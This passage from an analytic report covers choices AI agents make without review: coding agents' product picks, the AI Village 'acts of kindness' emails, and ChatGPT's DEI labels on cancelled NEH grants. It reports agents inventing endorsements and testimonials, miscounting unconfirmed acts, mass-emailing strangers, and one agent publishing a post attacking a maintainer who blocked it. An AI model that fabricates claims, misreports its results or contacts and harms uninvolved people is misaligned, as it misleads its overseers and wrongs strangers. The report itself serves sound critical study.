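Huq (2026), in *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*, had coding agents build 90 websites and checked their accessibility with three automatic tools. Across the sites, the tools found violations of 13 criteria of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, an international standard. This count shows the range of problems but not how many visitors they would shut out. Huq then repeated 24 of the builds with extra instructions on either accessibility in general or colour contrast. Both sets of instructions improved the scores significantly, but neither removed all the violations, and some of the changes broke other functions.

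A form field with no label for a blind visitor's screen reader is usually a defect, since leaving the label out helps nobody. Choosing pale grey text on a white background is closer to a value judgment, because some people find it elegant and others cannot read it. A site owner with good eyesight may like the look and never learn that there was a choice.

### Whose product the agent installs

Much of a website consists of other people's products, including libraries, which are packages of ready-made code, and services that companies run, such as payment or hosting. An agent told to "add payments" can choose a product, install it and write the code that connects it to the site.

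Ong and Vikati (2026) recorded such choices in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*. They publish as Amplifying, which also sells private versions of its tests to makers of developer tools. Those customers want agents to pick their products, so Amplifying profits if people believe that agents' picks matter. Its conclusions about market influence therefore deserve some caution, though it explains its method in detail.

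Ong and Vikati ran 2,430 open-ended prompts through Claude Code, using three models and four starter projects. No prompt named a product. Claude Code made a clear first choice in 2,073 responses. It chose the payment company Stripe in 64 of 70 responses about payments, and GitHub Actions in 152 of 162 about software for testing and releasing code. It mentioned Redux, a well-known library for tracking what a page is displaying, 23 times but never made it the first choice. In 12% of responses, it chose no product and wrote the feature itself. Claude Code also categorized its own responses, which could have biased the counts.

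The user would see some of these choices. Some prompts were requests for advice ("i need a database, what should i use"), so the user would at least read a recommendation. Others were orders ("add user authentication"), and a user who accepts the result without reading the code may never find out what the agent installed. In 136 responses (fewer than 6%), Claude Code asked a question instead of naming a product, such as how much work the system would have to handle.

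If the agent chooses a payment company for the baker's site, she pays the company's fees and accepts its terms, and the company can change both. Her customers' payment details go to a firm that neither she nor they picked. To leave, she would have to pay someone to rewrite that part of the site and move her records. In return, specialists look after the security of card payments. If the agent writes the code itself, the baker avoids those fees and terms but has to find someone to repair it. Sensible bakers could disagree about whether the independence is worth the extra upkeep.

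Ong (2026), in *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, gave Codex and Claude Code identical prompts in 12 categories. Their most frequent answers matched in seven. In six of those, the shared answer was to write custom code, so the agents agreed on only one product, the log viewer Grafana.

Two categories each included a product owned by one of the agents' makers. One was Statsig, which lets a company switch features on for some users and compare the results. The other was Bun, which runs programs written in JavaScript, the main language of web pages.

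| Product | Owner | Codex: first choice | Codex: mentioned at all | Claude Code: first choice | Claude Code: mentioned at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statsig | OpenAI | 27% | 41% | 0% | 28% |
| Bun | Anthropic | 13% | 73% | 63% | 97% |

Each agent favoured its own maker's product. Ong stresses that this does not prove deliberate steering, because the amount of documentation in the training data could produce the same gap. The Bun figures come from only 30 responses per agent, including repeats. Still, the product's owner benefits whatever the cause. A baker who uses Claude Code probably doesn't know that Anthropic owns Bun.

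Newer models seem to choose building over buying more often. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* repeated the first study's prompts with two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Custom code made up 21.4% and 20.5% of their choices, compared with 11 to 14% for the three older models. The change was largest for caching, which stores recent results so a site responds faster. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never wrote its own cache, while Fable 5 did so in 57% of its caching choices.

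AI systems can have mundane reasons for building something themselves instead of using an existing product. In one response, Fable 5 explained that it had written its own login because the login service Supabase needs an account that only the user can create. This let it finish the job without waiting for the user, but left her with a login system to maintain. In about a third of its custom builds, Fable 5 named a product that could replace its code later, so a user who reads the note learns that there was an alternative.

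*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) also found that models draw on a small set of products. The researchers gave models hundreds of varied tasks in the programming language Python and told them to use an outside library. Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries. The models tended to prefer established libraries, whereas Claude Code passed over the established library Redux in Amplifying's tests. The two studies, which used different models and kinds of task, both found that choices cluster on a few products, but they differed on which kind of product gains. Like the search agents that favoured Walmart, a coding agent that favours a few products can steer many separate projects to one supplier.

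### Old code as a rule for new code

An agent that extends an existing site also takes guidance from the code already there. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly existing code guides agents. They picked six minor programming choices where either option works, such as sending a record's identifier as the number 1 or as the text "1". Four agents, two running on Claude models and two on GPT models, added a feature to a small task-management program.

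When the program contained no relevant examples, the agents made the same choice in 359 of 360 runs. When the researchers rewrote all the relevant files to use the opposite option, the agents followed the files in 359 of 360 runs. This second result is less striking because the instructions told the agents to follow existing conventions. The researchers also tested the agents on four real open-source projects without any guidance about the choice. The agents matched the nearby code in all 945 usable cases for one choice and in 85% of cases for another.

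The agents were much more likely to follow files close to their work in the program than files further away. They adopted the less usual option 96% of the time when three files for the feature they were extending used it, but 4% of the time when the three files belonged to a parallel feature. One well-placed file could influence the agents more than two others.

A written rule could override the old code. Even when every existing file followed the old choice, agents made the new one in 59 of 60 runs if a rule stated it and gave it priority. They did so in 38 runs when shown an example of the new code, and in none without guidance. So the agents could depart from precedent easily, but someone had to know that there was a choice and write it down.

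Suppose the baker later asks for a second form, for children's baking classes. If the order form asks for a date of birth, the agent will probably copy the field, and may copy it again into a third form. Code rarely records why someone wrote it one way, so a later agent cannot tell a considered policy from an earlier agent's default. Magnus's "value inertia", in which old practices carry old priorities forward, can then begin with an hour-old decision that nobody made on purpose. Good choices can spread in the same way, and a site with consistent code is easier to maintain. But if the baker corrects the order form after the class form exists, an agent that later changes the class form may not apply the correction, since agents mostly follow the code closest to their task.

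This goes further than the experiment, which did not test whether agents copy a privacy setting as readily as the format of an identifier. Zhu and colleagues set the patterns in the existing code themselves, even in the open-source projects, and the choices they tested hardly affect anyone outside a project.

### Choices that users are glad to skip

A baker who hires a web developer doesn't want to hear about identifier formats, and an agent has little reason to raise them either. Most choices in software are just as trivial or technical. Ong and Vikati acknowledge that they can't tell whether Claude Code picks a product for its quality or because it appears often in the training data. If the reason is quality, the baker gets good advice without studying payment companies. Questions also take time, and people who do read the code already struggle. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026),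 69% of developers agreed that reading code line by line could not keep up with the agents.

But the baker can only give up her own say in these decisions. She may be happy not to think about contrast, but the customer who can't read the pale text didn't agree to it, and the families didn't agree to have their children's birthdays kept in her database. In the shoe-shop experiment, most participants were pleased with their pages, but none of the people who would have seen the fake reviews took part.

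Competence does not settle these cases either. An expert in online sales might choose the pre-ticked box precisely because she knows how well it increases sign-ups, but she can't decide from that knowledge alone how far a shop should go to get them.

How hard a choice is to reverse also matters. The baker can change a red button in a minute if a customer complains, so an agent that picks the colour without telling her does her little harm, even if she would have chosen another. But replacing a payment company after a year of orders is expensive, and she can't take back a list of birthdays that has already leaked.

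None of these studies asked people which choices they would have wanted to see, so we don't know how many matter. For the baker's site, the list might include only the date of birth, the deletion of old orders, the payment company and the pale text. She could decide all four quickly if she knew she had a choice.

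## People an agent decides to contact

The baker's customers chose to visit her site, but an agent with an email account can also contact people who have nothing to do with its task. The best-documented case comes from the AI Village, a project of the American non-profit Sage. Sage gives a group of AI agents their own computers and email accounts, plus a shared chat. It sets them a new goal most weeks and lets the public watch online.

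On 22 December 2025, Sage told ten agents to do random acts of kindness. AI Digest's project log, *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), includes the full message. Sage asked for as many acts as possible by the end of the week, for a variety of people, and recommended pursuing different ideas in parallel. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. Sage did not specify what counted as kindness, who should receive it or whether the agents could write to strangers.

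### How the goal became a list of names

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the log's account of the week, which carries a warning that it might contain errors. According to it, the agents divided up the work within minutes. Claude Haiku would thank people in the AI community, Claude Opus would email the maintainers of open-source software, and Gemini 3 Pro would fix bugs in public code. Opus started with Denis Pushkarev, who maintains a widely used library called core-js. By the end of the first day, Opus had sent 11 thank-you emails and Haiku 24. The next day, Claude Sonnet wrote to 14 craft bloggers. The recipients became more famous as the week went on. By Christmas Day, Haiku was writing to the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Fei-Fei Li, and the log's count of acts had reached 157.

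The agents carefully checked their emails using a procedure called "Law M", which confirmed that Gmail had displayed "Message sent" and that the email was in the Sent folder. It did not check whether the recipient had responded positively. The log mentions only one clearly positive response, from a woman who canes chairs, so by the organisers' rule almost none of the 157 acts should have counted. Counting them departed from the instruction, whereas writing to strangers was within the agents' discretion.

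In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) downloaded the transcripts behind the project's replay page to trace one email to Pike, who helped create the programming language Go and UTF-8, the standard way of encoding text online. On Christmas morning, Claude Opus 4.5 had already thanked two other programming language designers, Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum. It then chose Pike, describing him as "a legendary figure".

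Opus looked up Pike's email address in a commit, a saved change to a shared code project that records its author's email. GitHub, which hosts the code, can hide the email address on a person's profile, but anyone can read it by adding ".patch" to the commit's URL. Opus reported finding the address at 18:37 UTC. It typed a subject line and six paragraphs of thanks, and reported the email sent at 18:43. Then it began considering candidates for the next act.

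In the messages that Willison published, Opus tracked which fields it had filled in and noted that the Sent folder had grown from 58 emails to 59. It wrote nothing about whether Pike would want the email. Using an address from a commit also involved a value judgment, because programmers leave an address there to identify their work and could reasonably disagree about whether this invites fan mail.

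### After the complaints

Pike posted the email on the social network Bluesky with a furious reply, saying he couldn't remember the last time he was this angry. Dan Abramov, another programmer, asked Opus to tell the whole village that spamming people is not a kindness. Van Rossum replied, "Stop." These complaints are logged at 18:10 on Christmas Day, but that time cannot be right for van Rossum's, because Opus emailed him at 18:28. It is therefore unclear whether Opus had read Abramov's complaint when it wrote to Pike.

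On 26 December, the project's co-creator Adam Binksmith told the agents not to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first. The agents stopped their campaigns and began preparing contributions to other people's open-source projects, which the maintainers hadn't asked for and would also have had to deal with. About half an hour later, Binksmith ruled those out too. The agents then wrote a guide to "consent-centric" kindness and built a web form where people could request help. They asked Binksmith for approval to launch it, but he did not answer that day.

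AI Digest called this change of course impressive in its log. But in their first new plan, the agents followed the rule about email without applying the reason for it to code contributions. The complaints and Binksmith's orders also came so close together that we can't tell how the agents would have responded to the complaints alone.

Sage later added a stronger control. *How the AI Village works* (Binksmith, June 2026) explains that agents must now submit the recipient and text of any new outreach to staff, who approve it only if it offers the recipient substantial value. Staff had found that agents often overestimated this value or did not consider it.

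### Earlier emails to charities and journalists

The organisers had reason to expect the December emails. *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, a November 2025 post by Shoshannah Tekofsky on the project's website, describes two weeks in which four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to NGOs and game journalists.

One of the goals was to reduce global poverty. Claude Opus 4.1 built a tool that checks whether people are eligible for benefits, and the Claude agents promoted it to charities. Only Heifer International replied, and it declined twice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but "validated" it. In later emails, this became claims that Heifer found the tool valuable, that a senior director had tested it, and finally that Heifer was deploying it globally.

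For another goal, the agents made a daily word puzzle and offered it to journalists and podcast hosts. Their emails included invented testimonials and user numbers. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that major healthcare organisations had adopted the game. But all seven emails that Gemini 2.5 Pro sent were truthful.

These false claims are errors rather than value judgments, because no one has a legitimate interest in a charity reading a made-up endorsement. They still did Heifer some harm, since other charities received emails citing a recommendation it never gave. The value judgment was the decision to write to charities at all, which put the chance of spreading a useful tool ahead of the time of staff who had other work to do.

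Most of the 300 emails did little damage because the agents had made up the addresses, and only a few dozen reached anyone. In December, Opus took addresses from real commits, so its emails arrived. An agent that is better at its task can therefore do more harm if it chooses the wrong people to contact.

### Costs for people outside the task

The head teacher could have asked for a draft of her letter, and the baker can change a button after a customer complains, but an email can be reviewed only before the agent sends it. A stranger who reads it and decides it was a waste of time can't get that time back, and an apology would be another unrequested email. The stranger also never agreed to the task, cannot set limits on it, and may not know who is responsible. Willison notes that some people blamed Anthropic for the email to Pike because the sender's name was "Claude Opus 4.5", although Anthropic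 had no part in running the project.

The email to Pike ended with a notice that the project publishes conversations with its agents by default, so a recipient who replied to object risked having the objection published.

People also send unwanted letters to famous programmers, but a fan has to spend an evening on each one, which limits how many she writes and is part of what makes her thanks worth having. Opus took about six minutes to go from having Pike's address to sending the email. If 157 recipients each spent two minutes reading such a message, they would spend more than five hours in total, and the agents could have emailed thousands more people at little cost to Sage.

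Many agents may also pick the same people. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (September 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier published two emails from senders who described themselves as autonomous agents. One wrote that it had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10, and listed the captchas and other barriers that had stopped it from opening accounts. The other had surveyed the sign-up forms of 477 servers on the discussion network Lemmy and found that eight contained instructions meant to trap bots.

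Schneier guesses that the models' training data presents him as someone to write to about computer security problems, as many humans already do. If so, agents working for unrelated people could all choose to email him, and none of those people would see how many emails he gets. A reader asked whether the senders were autonomous, and Schneier conceded that a person might be behind them, though he thought both emails read like AI writing.

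These two emails are also less clearly a nuisance than the thank-you notes. They contain findings in Schneier's own field, and he thought them worth publishing. The sender of the first ended by telling him that it wanted nothing from him. Writing to him seems unlikely to earn that sender $5.25, so the person who set that task, if the story is true, may not have known that it would involve him.

Besides taking up a stranger's time, an agent can damage their reputation. AI Weirdness' *It's 11:00 pm. Do you know where your AI agent is?* describes an agent that submitted code to an open-source project whose rules forbade AI-generated code. After Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer, blocked it, the agent published an angry blog post that named him and called him a prejudiced gatekeeper. Anyone who searches for his name might find the post.

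### The organisers' defence

Binksmith told Willison that the agents need email accounts because Sage wants to know how well they do real work, such as running a shop or organising an event. He expected the time wasted to be "pretty minimal", but granted that Sage should probably have changed the prompt earlier, during the poverty goal. Tom Hawking's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited 'Act of Kindness'* quotes another part of the response, where Binksmith said that observing how agents pursue open-ended goals is "generally valuable and important".

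Willison made his main objection before Binksmith responded. He thought Tekofsky's post missed the point by concentrating on false claims. He argued that agents will obviously make mistakes, and that the problem was letting them email strangers without human review. In his view, a human should always decide whether to take up a stranger's time. After Binksmith's response, Willison commented only on the remedy. He had first thought Sage should disable the accounts instead of changing the prompt, but then realised that agents with unrestricted computers could sign up for free email elsewhere.

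Binksmith is probably right that most recipients lost little time, but Sage made that estimate without consulting them, and Pike's reaction shows how wrong it could be for a particular person. Staff could also have done most of the research without delivering the emails, missing only the recipients' reactions. They could have watched the agents choose names, find addresses and write messages, and then held the messages back, much as the later approval system allows.

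Willison's rule may be too broad. Damien Charlotin, commenting on Schneier's post, argues that some agents should contact outsiders, for example to report wrongdoing or get legal advice. An agent told to get a homeowner quotes from three plumbers also has to choose three strangers to contact, but plumbers advertise because they want such enquiries, whereas Pike had not asked for thanks from a machine.

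The Village is also weaker evidence about ordinary delegated work than its public logs might suggest. An outside observer concedes in Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that the Village is not a controlled study. The organisers asked for "as many" acts of kindness as possible and told the agents to spread out, which accounts for some of the volume. They also named no beneficiary, so the agents practically had to find someone. Nobody ran the same agents with a narrower goal for comparison, so we can't tell from this episode how often an agent would write to strangers while helping a head teacher with a letter.

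The organisers were also watching, but they generally avoid intervening to see what the agents do, and the emails went on for days. An employer who saw the same thing might have stopped it on the first afternoon. The episode does show that agents available in 2025 could turn a vague goal into a list of real people and contact them without help.

### Who gets the opportunity

An agent that invites a speaker or shortlists job candidates is giving someone an opportunity, whereas a thank-you note does little for the person who receives it. The people the agent passes over can't complain as Pike did, because they never find out.

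There seem to be no audits of agents that send such invitations, but several studies have asked models to name suitable people. *Whose Name Comes Up?* (Barolo, Valentin and colleagues, 2025) asked six models to recommend physicists. The models mostly named real scientists, but favoured senior and highly cited ones and under-represented Asian scientists.

The third study in the series, *Whose Name Comes Up? III*, comes closest to shortlisting. Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) had 43 models recommend professors to a recruiter or to a student looking for an advisor. They sent 928,800 queries, varying the language, the country, the field, the seniority of the professor and the number of names, and then looked up the recommended people in publication records.

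The models often failed to name junior professors when asked for them. They matched the requested career stage about 33 percentage points more often when the request was for senior professors. The user's country also mattered, even though the request did not ask for local candidates. The scholars the models named were about 30 percentage points less likely to work in the user's country when the user was in Ecuador than when the user was in Germany. Language and role made almost no difference. More capable models were more accurate, but they recommended much the same mix of people.

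Asking for ten names instead of one reduced the share of the scholars named who worked in the requested field by about 42 percentage points. So an agent that needs a long list of people to contact will probably write to more wrong people.

Users have limited ways to correct these habits. *Whose Name Comes Up? II* (Espín-Noboa and Méndez, 2026) tested three such ways on models that recommended physicists. Making the output more random changed the names without broadening the mix. Asking for a diverse list broadened the mix, but more of the names matched no physicist in the records. Web search, tested only with Google's Gemini models, kept accuracy high but made the lists less diverse by gender and ethnicity. Like the other studies in the series, this one inferred gender and ethnicity from people's names, which is error-prone.

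The evidence is mixed. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) examined who wrote the papers that models recommended and found no significant difference from real-world proportions by gender, race or country. However, recommending a paper is a different task from recommending a person, and it has its own bias. In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026), 39.2% of recommendations changed when the researchers altered only signs of prestige, mainly the publication venue.

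Outside universities, a recommendation can lead to a sale. In *Who Gets Named*, Żatuchin (2026) asked four models with web search about estate agents, car sellers and insurance brokers in several European countries, using questions such as "Who's the best real estate agent in Warsaw?" The models named an individual in at least 25.8% of the 2,400 answers, and the rate ranged from 9.3% for Gemini to 38% for Grok. Answers that named someone were somewhat more likely to cite that person's own website or an industry listing site. Żatuchin also compiled a list of 939 professionals from LinkedIn, and the models named only 26 of them. They also named many people who were not on the list, so the low number doesn't mean that a few people got all the recommendations.

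Żatuchin did not measure how good any of these professionals were, so the models may have picked well. But some buyers want a patient agent and others want a hard bargainer. GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 140 of the requests by asking which Dublin, Warsaw or Amsterdam the buyer meant.

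## Humanities grants classified by ChatGPT

In April 2025, scholars, museums and other organisations in the United States lost more than 1,400 federal grants. People whom a model leaves out of a recommendation never find out, but these grantees knew about their loss. They learned that ChatGPT had written many of the reasons for the cancellations only when they sued. Judge Colleen McMahon reconstructed the process in her May 2026 *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* and ruled the cancellations unlawful.

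The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which Congress created in 1965 to support work in fields such as history, literature and philosophy. Expert panels, NEH staff and a council of private citizens normally review applications before the chairman decides. One official with about two decades at the agency could recall only "a couple" of cancelled grants, where the recipient had broken the terms.

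### A second look at the grants staff had cleared

In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as far as the law allowed. NEH staff went through the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable.

On 12 March, NEH's leaders met Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House body set up that year to cut spending. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or judged humanities projects. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay", and sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". On 13 March, NEH sent the two men its staff's ratings.

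Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those that staff had marked as not applicable. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each project from the spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He wanted a factual answer in under 120 characters, with a yes or no followed by a brief explanation. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the groups that sued, counts 1,162 descriptions he submitted.

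Fox did not define DEI for ChatGPT, and the government admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. He and Cavanaugh did not read the applications or look at the projects' websites, so ChatGPT had only a brief description to work from. The phrase "at all" in the prompt was also a very low threshold, because a study of almost any human society relates to diversity in some way.

### Three answers, three meanings of DEI

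One grant was for a history called "How the City Became Plastic", about how the plastics industry persuaded or forced cities to rewrite their building codes and waste rules between 1950 and 1980. ChatGPT answered yes, explaining that the industry had influenced officials to favour plastics, and added the tag "#DEI". The answer mentions no disadvantaged group. It makes sense only if DEI covers any account of a powerful interest influencing public policy, which would include much of political history.

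Another project used multispectral imaging, which photographs a page at many wavelengths of light, to recover damaged ancient writings attributed to Moses but left out of the Hebrew Bible. ChatGPT connected the project to DEI because it would help explain Jewish thought. Here DEI seems to mean any study of a minority's culture, even if the project takes no position on how people should be treated today.

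The third project tested ways to digitise flap books, which have paper flaps for readers to lift, so that the flaps would still work on a screen. ChatGPT answered that the project filled a gap in current practice by "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts", where "inclusivity" meant including a kind of book.

It is hard to think of one useful definition that would produce all three answers. ChatGPT seems to have found a new connection for each description instead of applying a definition that Fox could have asked to see. Its explanations may not reflect what led to each yes, since the shopping agents described earlier gave reasons that did not match their choices.

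Some of these answers are mistakes. Nobody involved in the case proposed a meaning of DEI that would cover flap books, and Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman at the time, testified that the answer mischaracterised the grant. Other answers involved a real disagreement about what counts as DEI. One project would have digitised African-American newspapers from the mid-twentieth century, and ChatGPT classed it as DEI for sharing "underrepresented voices", but McDonald disagreed. Asked about another grant, he looked for evidence that the money would promote a social or political point of view. Fox used a broader test and considered a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black people after the Civil War, to be DEI because it focused on a single race. The newspapers count as DEI under Fox's test but not McDonald's, so choosing between the two is a value judgment that determines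 who loses funding.

McMahon also compared two projects about veterans. One would have held discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences, and ChatGPT classed it as DEI. In the other, veterans and serving members of the military would have read war literature, as would residents of West Texas in separate forums. ChatGPT said this project was not DEI because it "focuses on veterans". McMahon concluded that the difference was race. Her comparison is less rigorous than Rickman's care records, in which only the person's gender changed, because the two project descriptions also differed in other ways. But ChatGPT's explanation for the first project supports her reading, since it referred to the contributions of Chinese American veterans.

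She also suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and supplied them to please him. That is possible, but the opinion cites no test of it, and ChatGPT did sometimes answer no. The words "at all" and the missing definition could explain many of the strange answers on their own. Running the same descriptions again with a definition and a neutral question would help separate these explanations.

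ChatGPT also did not reliably follow the instructions it did receive. Its answer about plastics was about 180 characters long, well over the limit, and began with "This description", which ACLS says the full prompt told it not to use. Anyone who noticed these errors would have had a reason to check the content too.

### From the answers to the letters

Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into spreadsheets, in a column headed "DEI Rationale", and combined them with the staff's ratings. According to ACLS, he marked as DEI every grant that staff had flagged as at risk of promoting DEI or gender ideology. This erased the staff's distinctions between high, medium and low.

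McDonald received the resulting lists. He could read the explanations, but he testified that he did not know ChatGPT had produced them, and that he did not think AI was an appropriate tool for choosing grants to cancel. Fox told him there was "pressure from the top" to move quickly. Cavanaugh later testified that no pressure had come from the White House and that the claim was a tactic to speed things up.

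On 1 April, McDonald wrote to Fox that DOGE should let a project continue if its "DEI Rationale" made clear that the project had no DEI component. He added that the decision was DOGE's either way. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. If McDonald had known where the rationales came from, he could have challenged the whole method instead of arguing about individual grants.

The cancellation letters went out over the next few days from email addresses outside NEH. DOGE staff had drafted them and typed McDonald's signature. In one version, they wrote that the grant no longer served the agency's needs and priorities, and that NEH was redirecting its money to further the president's agenda. That version did not mention DEI or ChatGPT, so a recipient could not point out that ChatGPT had misread her project.

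People who lost grants had often planned their work around the money. Elizabeth Kadetsky, who teaches English at Pennsylvania State University, had a $60,000 grant for a book about the theft of an object from a temple in 1962 and the trade in antiquities. According to her complaint, NEH required her to take a year's leave from her job to write it. DOGE cancelled the grant before her leave began.

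The court did not learn about ChatGPT at first either. The government initially produced 27 documents as the full record of the decision, none of which mentioned keyword searches or AI. After McMahon ordered it to complete the record, it produced about 3,700 more.

### Who chose what

ChatGPT did not decide to cut humanities funding, but it did make one of the choices that led to the cancellations.

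| Choice | Who made it | What McDonald could see |
|---|---|---|
| To look for grants related to DEI | The president, in his orders | The orders |
| To ask whether a grant related "at all" to DEI | Fox | Nothing about the question |
| What counted as DEI in each description | ChatGPT | Its explanations, but not their source |
| To treat a yes as a reason to cancel | Fox and Cavanaugh | The lists |
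| To reject McDonald's request to spare some grants | Fox and Cavanaugh | Their refusal |

Gur-Arieh and her co-authors describe this problem, in which a model settles on a reading of an ambiguous word. Fox saw only a yes and a short reason, never a question such as "Does DEI include any study of an ethnic group?"

This unstated choice was still much easier to find than the gender bias in the care summaries, which showed up only across hundreds of pairs. The claim that flap books promote inclusivity looks odd as soon as someone reads it. Fox could have read all 1,162 answers in a little over three hours, at ten seconds each. McMahon found no evidence that Fox or Cavanaugh had meaningfully reviewed whether the explanations made sense, and the government could not name any grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT.

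It is less clear how many grants would have survived without ChatGPT. Cavanaugh confirmed that nothing related to DEI could go on the list of grants to keep, so a yes from ChatGPT was enough to rule out a grant. But DOGE also cancelled grants without a DEI label. The lists of grants to cancel had about 1,477 entries, and McMahon counted 1,057 grants that DOGE had labelled as DEI and cancelled for that reason alone, which leaves roughly 400 without the label. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, and McDonald testified that the aim was to start with "a clean slate" as far as possible. DOGE might therefore have cancelled many of the 1,057 anyway and given a different reason.

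### Blaming the tool

The government argued in court that if anyone had classified grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. The government also said Fox had used ChatGPT only to bring out the relevant context in the grant descriptions. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step".

McMahon compared this to the excuse used by one of the comedian Flip Wilson's characters, that the devil had made her do it. She reasoned that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question, set the test and then adopted the answers wholesale. She added that lawyers who file AI-invented citations could make the same excuse, yet courts punish them. Fox had also defended several of ChatGPT's classifications under oath. He agreed, for instance, that a documentary about Jewish women forced into slave labour during the Holocaust was DEI, because it focused on Jewish culture and women's voices.

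This reasoning leaves open whether careful checking by Fox would have given the government a better defence. Later in the opinion, McMahon stated a broader rule that does not depend on how well anyone checked. She wrote that when the government adopts AI-generated classifications in its official actions, they are "the Government's own for constitutional purposes". The harm comes from using the classifications to make decisions, so an official can't treat the AI as an independent party that intervened.

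I think the broader rule is sounder. If responsibility depended on how closely an official had read the answers, agencies would have a reason to read them less. But ChatGPT supplied meanings of DEI that Fox had not chosen and could not have predicted, and holding the government responsible does not make those meanings his considered view.

### The three grounds of the ruling

McMahon found the cancellations unlawful on three grounds. The first was that DOGE had no legal power to make them. Congress had given NEH's chairman authority over its grants, with advice from the council, and the president's orders gave DOGE only an advisory role.

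The government maintained that McDonald had made the decision, and he testified that he "was the final decider". According to ACLS, he and a colleague also compiled a list of grants they recommended keeping. But the judge found that DOGE had decided, and that McDonald, who had formal authority over the grants, had merely allowed it to use his name. She relied on his email of 1 April, the rejection of his recommendation, and his inability to explain why DOGE had kept some grants and cancelled others. This ground would apply even if Fox had read every application himself instead of using AI.

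The second ground was the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The government may not withdraw a benefit because it dislikes a recipient's viewpoint, and McMahon found that DOGE had cancelled grants because it associated them with DEI or with the Biden administration. The government replied that it does not have to pay for every kind of speech, and cited Supreme Court cases that upheld limits on funding. She answered that Congress had set those limits, whereas here it had told NEH to support work reflecting the country's diversity. She accepted that a new administration may set lawful priorities for future grants. In 2025, before the court knew that DOGE had used ChatGPT, she had already found that the free-speech claim was likely to succeed.

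ChatGPT's answers mattered most to the third ground, equal protection, which limits when the government can treat people differently by race, religion or sex. The judge found that in hundreds of cases ChatGPT had classed a grant as DEI solely because it involved a particular race, gender or other protected trait. Fox testified that he had done nothing to prevent discrimination by race. The search terms he chose without AI were further evidence. The government argued that the cuts rewarded merit and saved money, but the judge found no sign that DOGE had compared the merit of any projects, and a project's connection with an ethnic group does not show that it is wasteful.

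The ruling did not depend on whether ChatGPT had classified the grants correctly. A better model given a careful definition would probably have cleared the grants for the flap books and the plastics. It might still have flagged the grants for the newspapers or the film about Jewish women, and by McMahon's reasoning, cancelling those for their viewpoint would be just as unlawful.

### What remains open

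The ruling does not forbid agencies to use AI to sort grants or other documents. It also doesn't establish how much checking an agency must do, because Judge McMahon did not decide the claim that bears most directly on whether an official may rely on a one-sentence answer from a model. The plaintiffs brought that claim under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts overturn agency decisions that are "arbitrary and capricious", including those without a satisfactory explanation. McMahon left it undecided because the plaintiffs had already won on other grounds and recent Supreme Court orders had made it uncertain whether her court could hear it.

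The ruling also does not cover private organisations. The constitutional rights in this case restrict the government, so a private foundation that used the same question to reject applicants would raise different legal issues. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was not a defendant, and the judge did not have to consider whether a developer shares responsibility for how a model interprets an undefined term.

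The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional* reports that the government had to withdraw its cancellation letters but did not have to pay the plaintiffs immediately. Recipients who want a court to order payment may need to sue separately in the Court of Federal Claims, which handles contract claims against the government.

The plaintiffs filed one of the two appeals in August 2025, after an earlier ruling had dismissed some of their claims, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. That appeal concerns NEH's closed offices and eliminated programmes. ACLS's *Federal judge rules to restore National Endowment of the Arts funding* (2026) gave 29 May 2026 as the date for oral argument.

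The other appeal is the government's, against the May ruling. WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026) noted on the day of the ruling that it was unclear whether the government would appeal. Reports of an appeal followed in August 2026. The government had argued that the whole case belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. If a higher court agrees, it could overturn the decision without considering who was responsible for ChatGPT's answers.

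## How unreviewed choices become a transfer of authority

The school letter, the care summaries and the cancelled grants come from very different kinds of work, but the same four questions apply to all three.

| Case | What the instruction fixed | What the system settled | Could the person have seen it? | Who else it affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School letter | The news, the audience, sending | Leading reason, allergy warning, which parents | The opening, in a draft; the omissions, only in the files | Allergic children, parents who live apart |
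| Care summary | The record | Which illnesses to mention, and in what words | Not in a single summary | The person needing care |
| Training course | The question and the payroll file | Whom to count, how much evidence was enough | Only beside the other analyses | Staff, the training company |
| Desk lamp | Product, room, top price | The shop, and price against durability | Only beside the rejected lamps | Sellers |
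| Website | The product, more orders | Pressure on shoppers, data to keep, suppliers | On the page, yes; in the code, hardly | Customers |
| Acts of kindness | Many acts, varied recipients | Whom to email | Yes, staff could watch | Strangers |
| Humanities grants | A yes or no about DEI | What DEI meant | Yes, in the answers | Scholars, museums |

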